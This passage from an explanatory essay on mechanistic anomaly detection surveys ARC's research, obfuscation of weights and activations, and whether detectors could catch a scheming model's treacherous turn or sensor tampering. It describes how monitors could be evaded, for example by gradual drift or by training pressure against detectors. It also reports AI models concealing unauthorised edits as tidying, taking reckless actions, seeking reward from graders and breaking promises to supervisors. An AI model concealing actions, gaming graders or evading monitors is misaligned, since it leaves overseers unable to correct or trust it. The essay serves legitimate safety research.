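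Bushnaq and colleagues try to close this gap by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Their method looks for a decomposition in which the network needs as few subcomponents as possible on any one input. It must be possible to remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without much effect on the output. To enforce this, the method searches during training for the removals that change the output most. Earlier versions tried removals at random, which is a weaker test.

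A decomposition like this could supply the partial circuits described above. A detector could record which subcomponents a model needs on trusted inputs and flag any new input on which it needs others. To test how well they understood the subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues used them to edit by hand the part of a model involved in predicting emotions. That model was small, though, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter network would be about 15,000 times larger.

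### Obfuscated weights

Weights could be obfuscated as well as activations, as Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, discusses in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the new code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. A neural network is also a program, and if someone could obfuscate its weights in this way, it would be hopeless in the worst case to analyse the finished network or look for an explanation of its behaviour.

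ARC's answer is to watch the training process and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. Winer believes such monitoring is necessary for any detector that has to withstand an adversary. It might work for a developer worried about a treacherous turn in its own model, but it would not help a company that downloads a model from someone it does not trust, because the company never sees the training. The original plan is therefore vulnerable to obfuscation by a person who has planted a trigger and knows how to hide it. So far this vulnerability is a theoretical worst case, whereas attackers have already obfuscated activations in practice.

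### Safe distillation and the chess example

MAD is difficult partly because nobody has defined exactly what an anomaly is. ARC therefore also considered a simpler problem, safe distillation, in which the definition is clear. A trusted but slow model reaches its answers through long chains of reasoning. Developers train a fast, capable but untrusted model to give the same answers, and worry that it will stop doing so once it is in use. An anomaly is any case in which the fast model does something that the slow one would not have done. The detector has to find these cases in about the time the fast model takes, so it cannot run the slow model and compare.

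This may seem feasible because the fast model has learned to solve the same problems, so it may well compute the right answer internally, and the detector would only have to find it. ARC's rough idea was to look for circuits that play the same role in both models and use them to locate the honest answer in the fast model.

Matolcsi's counterexample is chess. The slow model is minimax, an algorithm that considers every possible continuation of the game and assumes that each side makes its best move. It plays perfectly but takes exponential time. The fast model is a strong neural network that often chooses the same moves. Suppose the network sometimes makes a bad move on purpose. Detecting this by ARC's method would require matching parts of the network to parts of minimax. But the network does not search the whole game, and Matolcsi cannot imagine what such a correspondence would look like.

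He expects similar trouble in more realistic cases. If the fast model answers in a single pass and the slow one reasons at length, their internal steps may have little in common. If the slow model can also search the internet or consult people, an explanation of why the two agree would have to include facts about websites and human experts.

The example is convincing against matching the two models part by part, but it may not rule out every explanation of why they agree. People can explain why a strong player often finds the best move without describing minimax, for instance by pointing out that extra pieces usually lead to a win and that the player counts them. A similar explanation for the network would only have to connect its own methods to good play. If the network then gave up its queen for nothing, those methods would not account for the move. ARC's newer aim of predicting from the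 network itself how much a lost queen matters would require such explanations, but ARC has not yet produced one for a chess network. Even with one, the slow model would only define the anomaly and would not help find it, which was Matolcsi's broader complaint.

### Where ARC's programme stands

ARC has moved away from working on MAD directly. Winer lists it as an optional ingredient of the research plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. He also says that he does not speak for the whole organisation and that many of his colleagues are still optimistic. He thinks MAD would solve both deceptive alignment (a model behaving well only to avoid correction) and reward hacking if it worked.

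ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A model that sabotages one output in a billion would probably pass a test on a million inputs, so ARC wants to calculate such rates from the weights. It conjectures that for any network architecture, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling on randomly chosen networks of that architecture. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

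In May 2026, ARC published a first substantial result in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple type of neural network. ARC wanted to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. ARC's algorithm instead starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running the network. It keeps track of the most important ways in which the activations depart from a Gaussian.

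For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, ARC's algorithm reaches a similar error about *n* times faster than sampling if the network is wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. It did even better on rare events. Taking *N* samples reveals almost nothing about an event with a probability far below 1/*N*. With a similar amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N* with an error of less than 30%.

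These networks were untrained, so they had no learned behaviour to explain or deception to find. In a trained network, patterns that the algorithm ignores can become important. ARC suspects the algorithm could handle this if it received some form of "advice" about which patterns to track, updated at each step of training. This advice would play the role of the explanation in the original plan. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, expects the inductive step to be much harder, and says it is a long way from training frontier models by this method. It has also set up a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

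Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. He describes its work as depending on two assumptions: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely to be true and the second is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He still agrees with the idea behind MAD, that explaining a regularity would help developers define what they want in terms of its causes. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding any explanation at all.

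## The view that a model's own treachery would be easier to catch

Bailey and colleagues tested attacks designed by people who knew which detectors they had to beat. A treacherous turn would have no such designer, so a detector that fails against a determined attacker might still catch a model that turns against its overseers on its own.

### Attackers, searches and schemers

Anomalies can also come from a search over plans, like the one in the SmartVault, which may select tampering only because it makes the footage look good. Another possible source is a scheming model, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. An outside attacker, a search over plans, and a scheming model differ in how far they can adapt to a detector.

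| | Outside attacker | Search over plans | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input? | The attacker | The search, which tries many action sequences | Mostly users and circumstances, though the model's actions affect what it encounters later |
| Who shapes the weights? | The attacker, if they can poison the training data or publish the model; otherwise the developer | The developer, who trains the predictor to be accurate | The developer, who trains the model for reward; the model has some influence through how it behaves in training |
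| Who knows the detector? | The attacker, in the worst case | Nobody, but the search gets a verdict on every plan if overseers use the detector as a filter | Possibly the model, if it has read about such detectors |
| How many attempts? | Many, if the attacker can practise on a copy | As many as there are plans to consider | Perhaps one, if a failure leads to retraining; more if failures go unnoticed |

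In a plan search, the danger comes from choosing among so many plans. No part of the system, including the predictor, has to be deceptive.

The chance of evading a detector depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 ways of tampering with the sensors. A scheming model that picks one way without regard to the detector has a 0.1% chance of getting past it. An attacker who can try 10,000 ways on a copy of the system should expect to find about 10 that work, and needs only one. A search that considers 10,000 ways will also find about 10 that the detector misses, although it won't necessarily choose any of them.

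### Why treachery might be visible

When researchers train a backdoor into a model, the same training can shape the activations that accompany the misbehaviour. The case for optimism is that a scheming model's first takeover attempt would have no such training behind it, as Jenner and colleagues noted, so gradient descent would not have adjusted the activations that go with it. Those activations could still look normal by accident, as happened when a model's hostility to software engineers went almost undetected in the experiment by Keenan and colleagues, but nothing would have selected for that.

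Keeping its activations normal-looking may also make a model less capable. Bailey and colleagues found that evading monitors made a model perform worse on a complex task, writing code in the database language SQL. They call this an "obfuscation tax". Overthrowing its overseers is presumably harder than writing SQL, so a scheming model might have to choose between staying hidden and succeeding. However, the tax might shrink as models improve, and it might not apply to simple sabotage.

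A scheming model may also have little information about the detector. Its training data may describe MAD, but would not reveal which layers its overseers monitor or what threshold they use. Even with this information, the model would need enough control over its own activations to use it.

The most distinctive part of the case is that the model's decision to defect depends on a belief that played no such part in training. Xu told Filan that in the standard example, a deceptive model constantly checks, "Will I get away with murder?" The answer is always no in training, but in deployment the model eventually finds a situation where the answer is yes, and acts on it.

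A density detector could be very sensitive to a change like this. Suppose a model represents its estimated chance of a successful takeover as a single activation, which has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 on trusted inputs. If it rises to 0.9, it is 88 standard deviations from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies any change in a belief that hardly varied in training. But real models may spread a belief over many activations that vary for other reasons. Engineers who simplify their statistics by discarding the directions with the least variance could also discard the one that represents this belief.

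Xu adds a reason to think that false alarms would be manageable, at least if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Suppose a detector flags any internal check that gives a result never seen on a million trusted inputs. If only one input gives the rare result, out of the trusted inputs and the next new one, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the new input triggers a false alarm on that check is about one in a million. If the model has 1,000 such checks, the detector could raise up to about one false alarm per 1,000 inputs, but the overseers could reduce this rate by collecting more trusted data.

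ARC also argues that unfamiliar situations are easier to handle when the target is treachery rather than measurement tampering. When the task is to protect a diamond, the detector must accept new ways of protecting it, or the system will be of little use. For deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise the model more closely there.

All this assumes that the turn is sudden. *EIS VIII An Engineer's Understanding of Deception* credits Charlie Steiner with pointing out that backdoored models usually misbehave as soon as they encounter the trigger, whereas a treacherous turn may be gradual, as when a model slowly accumulates power. A model could then make many small attempts, none of which requires it to believe that it can take over today. A detector that always compares the model with the same trusted set might still detect the drift. But if overseers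 keep expanding that set with recent outputs that passed, each small step will make the next one look more normal.

### Internal signals during untrained misbehaviour

Until recently, most evidence about the internal signs of treachery came from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. For example, Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when such "sleeper agents" were about to defect. Since 2026, some evidence has also come from misbehaviour that nobody deliberately trained in.

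Much of it concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, largely because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports a few episodes in which early versions of the model took actions they were not supposed to take and tried to hide them. In one, also described in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the model gave itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to, then hid what it had done and described this as innocent tidying.

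Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations during these episodes and found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. These features were active even when the model's output and written reasoning left it unclear whether it knew it was being deceptive.

Later models show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive as it takes them.

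*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites related findings about graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs. In Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Fable 5, probes distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

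These findings support the view that untrained misbehaviour can leave internal traces, but they are weaker evidence that MAD would catch it. The researchers used features and probes that already had labels, such as "concealment", whereas a MAD detector has no labels. It would have to detect that these features were unusually active compared with a trusted set, and concealment features might also be active when a model writes a detective story.

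One of Anthropic's methods is closer to anomaly detection. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's techniques, describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts in which features reached the 99th percentile of their activity. The flagged transcripts included episodes of strategic manipulation and bypassed security. But the threshold is relative, so it flags some transcripts even if all of them are harmless. If each of 20 unrelated features flagged 1% of transcripts, together they would flag about 18%, which a person or another system would then have to read. According to the summary, a tool Anthropic used to turn activations into text may make things up, so the company relied on ideas that came up consistently.

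The system cards also include only the episodes that researchers noticed because something in the model's behaviour, text or activations stood out. If a model misbehaved while all of these looked ordinary, the episode would be missing from the record. We therefore cannot use the system cards to estimate what share of untrained misbehaviour a detector would miss.

Most of the transgressions were shortcuts towards a goal that a user had set, and none of these models was attempting a takeover. Anthropic says that the transgressions were very rare in early versions of Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company warns that its current methods could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action in significantly more advanced systems.

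### Would the model defect for its usual reason?

Filan suggested that the day-50 model might be following a single plan all along, and the same could be true of scheming models in general. He compared the problem to learning chess after other board games. The player thinks about new things, such as tempo and position, but reasons the same way at a high level. A detector that misses differences like these might also miss the difference between waiting to take over and taking over.

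Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, makes the same objection more bluntly, describing a schemer as a model that always takes whichever action is most useful for gaining power. Such a model would behave well in training and later betray its overseers for the same reason.

Jenner replies that MAD cannot accept just any description as a reason. Attributing everything a schemer does to the pursuit of its goals doesn't explain why one output serves those goals better than another. Good behaviour served them in training because the model did not expect a takeover to succeed, while attempting one serves them now because the model expects it to work. Jenner hopes that any sufficiently good explanation of the attempt would have to mention this belief.

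The reply needs one more step. Let *b* be 1 if the model believes it can succeed and 0 if it does not, and let its output on an input *x* be *g*(*b*, *x*). In training *b* is always 0. Consider two explanations of the model's behaviour there:

- The output is *g*(*b*, *x*), whatever *b* is.
- The output is *g*(0, *x*).

Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, and both include the belief. But when *b* changes to 1, the first still explains the output, so a detector that relied on it would not raise an alarm. The second does not explain the output if the model does something it would not have done with *b* at 0. So the detector has to treat the belief's value in training, and not just the belief itself, as part of the normal reason for the output.

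Christiano's algorithm does this by taking the minimum over all plausibly good sub-explanations. The second explanation is one of these because it accounts for all of the trusted behaviour, so the algorithm flags the defection. However, the algorithm can also flag harmless changes in anything else that stayed constant in training, such as the year.

The objection has less force against density detectors, which don't use explanations. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance can flag a takeover if the change in belief moves the activations far enough from their usual values, whether or not the takeover has the same reason as good behaviour. However, the obfuscation finding applies most directly to density detectors.

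### Strategic behaviour in the trusted set

The optimistic case also assumes that the trusted set shows what the model does when it is not scheming. But a scheming model may have been scheming throughout training, a possibility Vikrant Varma raised in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's essay. If deceptive reasoning helps cause a model's outputs in training, perhaps because the model has read about anomaly detection, then a correct explanation of those outputs will include that reasoning, and a detector might accept it as normal.

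Christiano replied with the example of a model that decides on every input whether to tell the truth or carry out a treacherous turn, and in training always decides to tell the truth. Replacing this decision with the constant "tell the truth" would leave the model's behaviour in training unchanged, so a sub-explanation that makes this replacement accounts for the trusted data. The same sub-explanation does not account for a later lie, so the algorithm flags the lie as potentially abnormal. This holds however much the model schemes in training, as long as its scheming always leads to the same decision.

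The reply fails if the decision varies. Matolcsi suggests that a deceptive model might already commit small, invisible acts of subversion during training. If it slants one answer in 100, a sub-explanation that fixes the decision at "tell the truth" accounts for only about 0.99 of the trusted behaviour. If the overseers have set *ε* at 0.001, a sub-explanation must account for at least 0.999, so this one no longer qualifies. Those that do qualify must include the model's strategic choices, and they may also account for a later betrayal. Raising *ε* to 0.02 would solve this problem but would let the algorithm ignore more of the model's legitimate reasons, causing more false alarms.

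An experiment by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests that the problem may extend beyond hypothetical schemers. They measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards by fine-tuning two copies of the same model, each on a different large collection of invented documents. In one collection, OpenAI's grader rewards completing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed.

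The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so that the copies could not just imitate a described behavior. The two parties also want conflicting things, so a model that does what the grader wants can't be explained as trying to please its developers. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it, so a model that did what the grader wanted could have been trying to please its developers.

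Højmark and colleagues then gave the models a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. A model could keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
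|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A test in which models could falsify reports gave a similar result. The researchers also looked at harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while how they resolved conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was not uniform, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations.

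Højmark and colleagues did not study anomaly detection, so applying their result to trusted sets is an inference. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, its good behaviour in a trusted set is already partly strategic. Overseers could not remove such cases by checking the outputs, because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

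How much this would harm a detector depends on the training data. If the grader rewarded honesty in every trusted case, the model's belief about the grader would be constant, and Christiano's reply would apply. But reinforcement learning often uses many environments whose graders reward different things. The model's belief would then vary, and the model would normally adjust its behaviour to match, so a detector might not flag a lie that resembled another such adjustment.

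Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's awareness of graders increased during training but was lower in settings that resembled deployment. A detector whose trusted set comes from training might therefore flag ordinary deployment as unusual. Overseers could stop these alarms by adding deployment data to the trusted set, but the detector would then treat the absence of a grader as normal. That would remove a useful warning if the model behaved well only because it expected to be graded.

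The result also does not show that o3 was scheming. The researchers define reward-seeking to include both models that want reward for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, and only the latter fit the usual picture of a treacherous turn. Jenner finds it scary to rely on a trusted set produced by AIs that are already scheming. He would accept MAD as the sole defence in that case only if he were highly confident in the method.

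### Evasion pressure without intent

Developers could unintentionally train a scheming model's weights to evade a detector, even though the model did not design them to do so. The simplest way would be to penalise the model during training whenever the detector raises an alarm. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in a way that the detector misses. Gradient descent favours whichever change lowers the penalty more easily, so the model could learn to evade the detector without intending to deceive. Jenner and colleagues listed as an open question whether a policy trained against a detector would stop tampering or merely learn to evade the detector, and they expected the answer to depend on the details.

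Discarding models that set off the detector has a similar effect. Suppose that developers train 100 models, of which 10 are schemers, and that the detector flags nine of the schemers and none of the honest models. If the developers discard those nine, only one of the remaining 91 models is a schemer, so the chance of deploying one falls from 10% to about 1.1%. But the detector will miss the one that is left. Developers who use the detector to choose a safer model therefore cannot also expect it to catch 90% of schemers when they use it to monitor the model they deploy.

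Plan searches face the same pressure if overseers use the detector to choose plans. In ARC's original proposal, the system selects plans for which the diamond appears safe and the detector finds no sign of an abnormal reason. Suppose the search considers 10,000 honest plans, of which 9,500 pass the detector, and 10,000 tampering plans, of which 10 pass. If the system picks a passing plan at random, the chance that it involves tampering is about 0.1%. But if it picks the plan with the best-looking footage, it may choose a tampering plan almost every time, because fake footage can look better than anything a real camera would record.

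A smaller search would reduce the pressure. If it considered only 100 tampering plans, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one passed. But the overseers would also have fewer honest plans to choose from, and might miss a good defence. They can at least control the size of the search, unlike an attacker's persistence.

The situation is less clear when developers retrain a model on a case the detector flagged, as ARC suggests. If trusted supervisors provide the right answer for that case, the training rewards good behaviour and does not directly reward avoiding an alarm. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what is rewarded in particular settings. They also count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking model that learned about the detector might therefore try to satisfy it too.

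Developers could keep the detector's scores out of the training objective, but they would still have to decide when to stop retraining. If they stop once the detector no longer raises alarms, the model may have stopped trying to defect, or it may have changed so that the detector misses its attempts.

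## The view that telling bad anomalies from harmless ones is the harder problem

Even a detector that no model or attacker could evade would show only that an output came from an unfamiliar mechanism, not whether that mechanism was harmful. Useful AI systems often have to do harmless things for new reasons, so on this view MAD would struggle even if obfuscated activations did not exist.

### New ways to protect a diamond

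Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, gives an example with unfamiliar technology. No case in the trusted set involves nanobots. After deployment, a robber sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. The cameras show a diamond because it is still there, but physics that played no part in any trusted case kept it there. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could accept this defence as normal and still flag tampering with the cameras.

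Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC agreed that a detector based only on a trusted set would raise some false alarms like this, but not on how many. He expected them constantly, even when a robber used a somewhat different drill. Others thought that only stranger events would trigger them. He was not sure this was a real disagreement, because nobody had a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count. In a reply to his posts, another ARC researcher listed false positives among the most serious objections to ARC's plans.

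A reader called Vaniver raised this problem as soon as the Alignment Research Center published the idea in a 2022 essay. Vaniver argued in the comments that the important cases are typically those in which we want an AI system to act for unusual reasons. For example, if it designs a drug for an incurable cancer, there are no earlier cures to compare the drug with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can stay healthy for a different one. Vaniver had already suggested that something like this might work for health, but perhaps not for the design of a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy.

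Xu told Filan that distinguishing bad anomalies from harmless ones was "in some sense, the heart of the issue". If a meteor is about to hit the Earth, he wants an AI system to be free to try something drastic to deflect it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. He hopes that many new situations will not involve new mechanisms. For example, an AI journalist that has never covered a coup can still describe what its cameras show, as it always has, and a detector should flag the journalist only if it starts making things up. Filan was sceptical, because an AI system commanding the army during that coup would have to think about problems it had never faced.

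Still, neither Christiano nor Xu thought novelty was the most likely reason for MAD to fail. Christiano thought that if it failed, it would probably be because researchers couldn't define explanations or couldn't find them. Xu thought the most likely outcome was that nothing would work, but that anything that did would probably handle new situations too. Both were talking about detectors based on explanations. Density detectors already exist, so harmless novelty is a problem for them now.

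### How a good defence gets a score of zero

Christiano's algorithm flags an input if any "plausibly good" sub-explanation fails to account for it. In the earlier example, *ε* was 0.001, so a sub-explanation had to account for at least 99.9% of the trusted behaviour. Stopped thefts made up almost 10% of that behaviour, and the detector accepted them.

Suppose thieves are much rarer. The diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (99.94% of cases), because somebody tries and the system stops them (0.05%), or because somebody tampers with the sensors (0.01%).

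| Reasons kept | Share of behaviour | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, theft stopped, tampering | 1.0000 | Yes |
| No theft, theft stopped | 0.9999 | Yes |
| No theft, tampering | 0.9995 | Yes |
| No theft | 0.9994 | Yes |
| Theft stopped, tampering | 0.0006 | No |

"No theft" now qualifies on its own, but it doesn't account for a stopped theft or tampering, so both score 0 and the detector flags them. The Alignment Research Center worries that anomaly detection may "work too well", flagging a creative defence as well as tampering.

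A smaller *ε* would help here. At any value from 0.0001 to just under 0.0005, a sub-explanation can leave out tampering but not stopped thefts, so the detector flags only tampering. But the top of this range is only five times the bottom, compared with about a thousand times in the earlier example, so the overseers would need a much better idea of how common tampering was. If the trusted data contained no stopped thefts, no value would work, because a sub-explanation could leave them out and still explain the trusted data just as well. The overseers could stage robberies and add them to the trusted set, but only kinds they had thought of.

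### Ten thousand false alarms for one real case

Suppose that a model commits one treacherous act per million outputs. Its detector catches every such act but also flags 1% of harmless outputs. For every million outputs, the overseers get one real alarm and about 10,000 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

P(treachery | alarm) = 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

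or about one in 10,000. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, checking them all takes more than 800 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless output in a million.

A detector that flags only what it has never seen in a million trusted inputs might come close to that rate, but Xu's argument for this assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. *MAD Agenda*, a set of notes on open problems in the field, points out that many inputs in deployment probably differ somewhat from those in training. If 5% of outputs involved something new and the detector flagged them all, it would raise 50,000 false alarms per million outputs. A second detector might not help much. If both had a 1% false-positive rate and made independent mistakes, requiring both to raise an alarm would reduce false alarms from 10,000 per million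 to about 100. But a new kind of defence is new to both detectors, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

Many alarms may have the same cause, so overseers may need to do fewer investigations than there are alarms. Xu mentions a model that has only seen dates before 2023 and is then deployed in 2024. Every output might set off an alarm, but the overseers could investigate the new date once and add it to a list of accepted mechanisms. If 10,000 false alarms came from 20 new mechanisms, 20 investigations might be enough. This requires the detector to identify which mechanism is new. A Mahalanobis distance cannot do this by itself because it is a single number.

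False alarms also do less harm if overseers can discard what the detector flags, as Johnston and colleagues suggest for training signals. Losing 1% of the harmless signals would usually matter little, unless they were the only examples that taught the model something new.

### Where the histories of two sensors meet

ARC has proposed a way to accept new defences without also accepting tampering. Filan imagines that the devil appears and the AI system can keep the diamond safe only by playing chess against him. Xu concedes that this is probably a new mechanism for protecting a diamond. But the overseers do not mind why the diamond is still in the vault, as long as it appears on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is there.

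ARC thinks that a detector with only one sensor cannot tell bad anomalies from harmless ones. A chain of causes leads from the defence to the diamond and then to the camera, and nothing in it shows that the diamond is the part the overseers care about. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, can show this. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the AI system stops a thief, the diamond's presence causes both the camera and the plate to give good readings. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings do not share that cause.

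To use this, ARC redefines the behaviour to be explained as both sensors giving good readings together. A sub-explanation must still account for at least 1 − *ε* of this behaviour on trusted data, and it must also account for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector looks for the one that accounts for the least of the two readings occurring together. If that amount is low, it flags the input.

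Xu illustrates this with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops a robber. The fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors register a diamond. A search for the cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors would select tampering, which costs $2, over the wall, which costs $3.

To see how the detector would treat these plans, suppose the diamond is present half the time in the trusted data. Suppose also that when it is absent, each sensor independently registers it by mistake one time in 1,000, so both are wrong together one time in a million. A sub-explanation that rules out simultaneous false readings would therefore still account for all but about a millionth of the trusted behaviour.

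- **The tampering plan:** A sub-explanation has to include the effects of the fourth and fifth levers, or it could not account for each reading. But it can still assume that false readings never coincide, which leaves the joint reading unexplained. The detector flags the plan.
- **The wall:** A sub-explanation has to include the wall, or it could not account for either reading. It also has to include the fact that a diamond makes both sensors register it, because this accounts for nearly all of the trusted behaviour. Together, these account for the joint reading, so the detector accepts the plan.

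Xu admits that it sounds absurd to explain each reading but not both together, since in ordinary logic explaining each one would explain both. But a heuristic argument estimates probabilities and correlations, and need not include every logical consequence of what it contains. It can include the tampering with each sensor and leave out the correlation this produces.

Filan objected that the tampered readings also have a common cause, since the AI system wanted both sensors to show a diamond. Xu replied that wanting this is not enough to make it happen, so the explanation also has to include how the plan worked, which still involves manipulating two sensors. He found the question confusing, though, partly because an AI system might always have been trying to make the diamond look safe. The overseers would then need some other way to know that their trusted set was free of tampering.

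A convincing fake may be a harder case, because both sensors would respond to a single object, as they normally do. ARC points out that the real world has a much richer set of relationships than two sensors provide. For example, a diamond normally stays the same over time, which might help expose the swap.

The proposal could also raise false alarms when the sensors improve. If people are among the sensors, an AI system that keeps them healthy might change how often their judgements agree. Xu suggests making such changes slowly. For example, overseers who add a sixth camera can use the first five to check a new trusted set and then redefine "normal" for all six.

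### Removing parts of a plan

Matolcsi describes a related proposal based on the idea that half-finished tampering tends to be visible. If an AI system honestly defends the diamond, removing some of its actions, such as locking the door, may let the robber succeed, and every camera would then show an empty pedestal. If the system instead tampers with two cameras, removing one of those actions leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none. The overseers could use the predictor to check what the cameras would show if the system carried out only parts of its plan, and reject the plan if the cameras ever showed different things.

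If the system wrote its plans in English, deleting sentences would be easy. But ARC has to assume that people may not be able to read the plans, so it would need a principled way to divide them up. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he never saw a concrete proposal for doing this with heuristic arguments. He also raises three objections to the test itself.

One problem is that the predictor cannot try every subset of a plan's steps, since a 40-step plan has 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. Matolcsi is not very worried about this, because a more efficient search would probably work. For instance, suppose there are two cameras and tampering with each takes one step. A random selection that keeps each step with a 50% chance will keep exactly one of those two steps half the time, so ten random selections would miss the tampering only about once in 1,000 times.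 If tampering with each camera took many steps, random selections would usually break both attempts, and the overseers would do better to remove one step at a time.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI system might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI system to do it. Removing the decision to hire them removes all of the tampering at once, so the cameras still agree. ARC hopes to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include the hired people tampering with each camera, and leaving out the tampering with one camera would make the cameras disagree. But an explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the cameras would agree if that were left out.

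ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* instead suggests that overseers could closely supervise an AI system for signs that it is handing the job to somebody else, and could use friendly AI systems to defend the sensors. Christiano thinks examples that involve outside agents are a poor reason to abandon an approach early, since separate tactics can often handle them. This seems reasonable if the system has to hire people openly, but it requires overseers to recognise delegation.

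The third objection is that the robber may also tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI system protects both the diamond and the cameras. If the overseers remove its defence of the diamond and of one camera, the robber steals the diamond and fakes the footage from that camera, while the other camera shows an empty pedestal. The cameras disagree, so the test rejects an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness, and Matolcsi knew of no solution. The test could also accept a bad plan. If the AI system does nothing, the robber fakes the footage from both cameras, and the overseers have no actions to remove that would make the cameras disagree.

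### When the two mechanisms cannot be told apart

Both proposals assume that something in the predictor's computation distinguishes real safety from tampering. ARC is not sure this is always true, and uses a test for prime numbers to show what could go wrong. To test whether a number *n* is prime, the Fermat test checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*, for a random *a* smaller than *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass, the smallest being 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

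Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons, but the test does not distinguish between them. Similarly, a predictor might predict good sensor readings both when things are really safe and when the sensors have been tampered with, without computing anything that separates the two cases. Mathematicians eventually found better tests for primes, and ARC knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that cannot be told apart efficiently. Even so, Christiano guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

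If it is false, developers could instead make tampering harder than doing the job properly, by installing many redundant sensors and studying how someone might compromise them. ARC finds it frightening to rely on this, because the most capable AI systems might still "want" to tamper and be held back only by the balance of physical power.

### Flagging everything new

The two-sensor and plan-removal proposals are meant for tampering and offer little help against a treacherous turn in which the model starts acting regardless of what the cameras show. There, the overseers could fall back on ARC's suggestion of flagging everything unfamiliar and supervising the model more closely. A false alarm then takes some of their time, but the model can still do new things.

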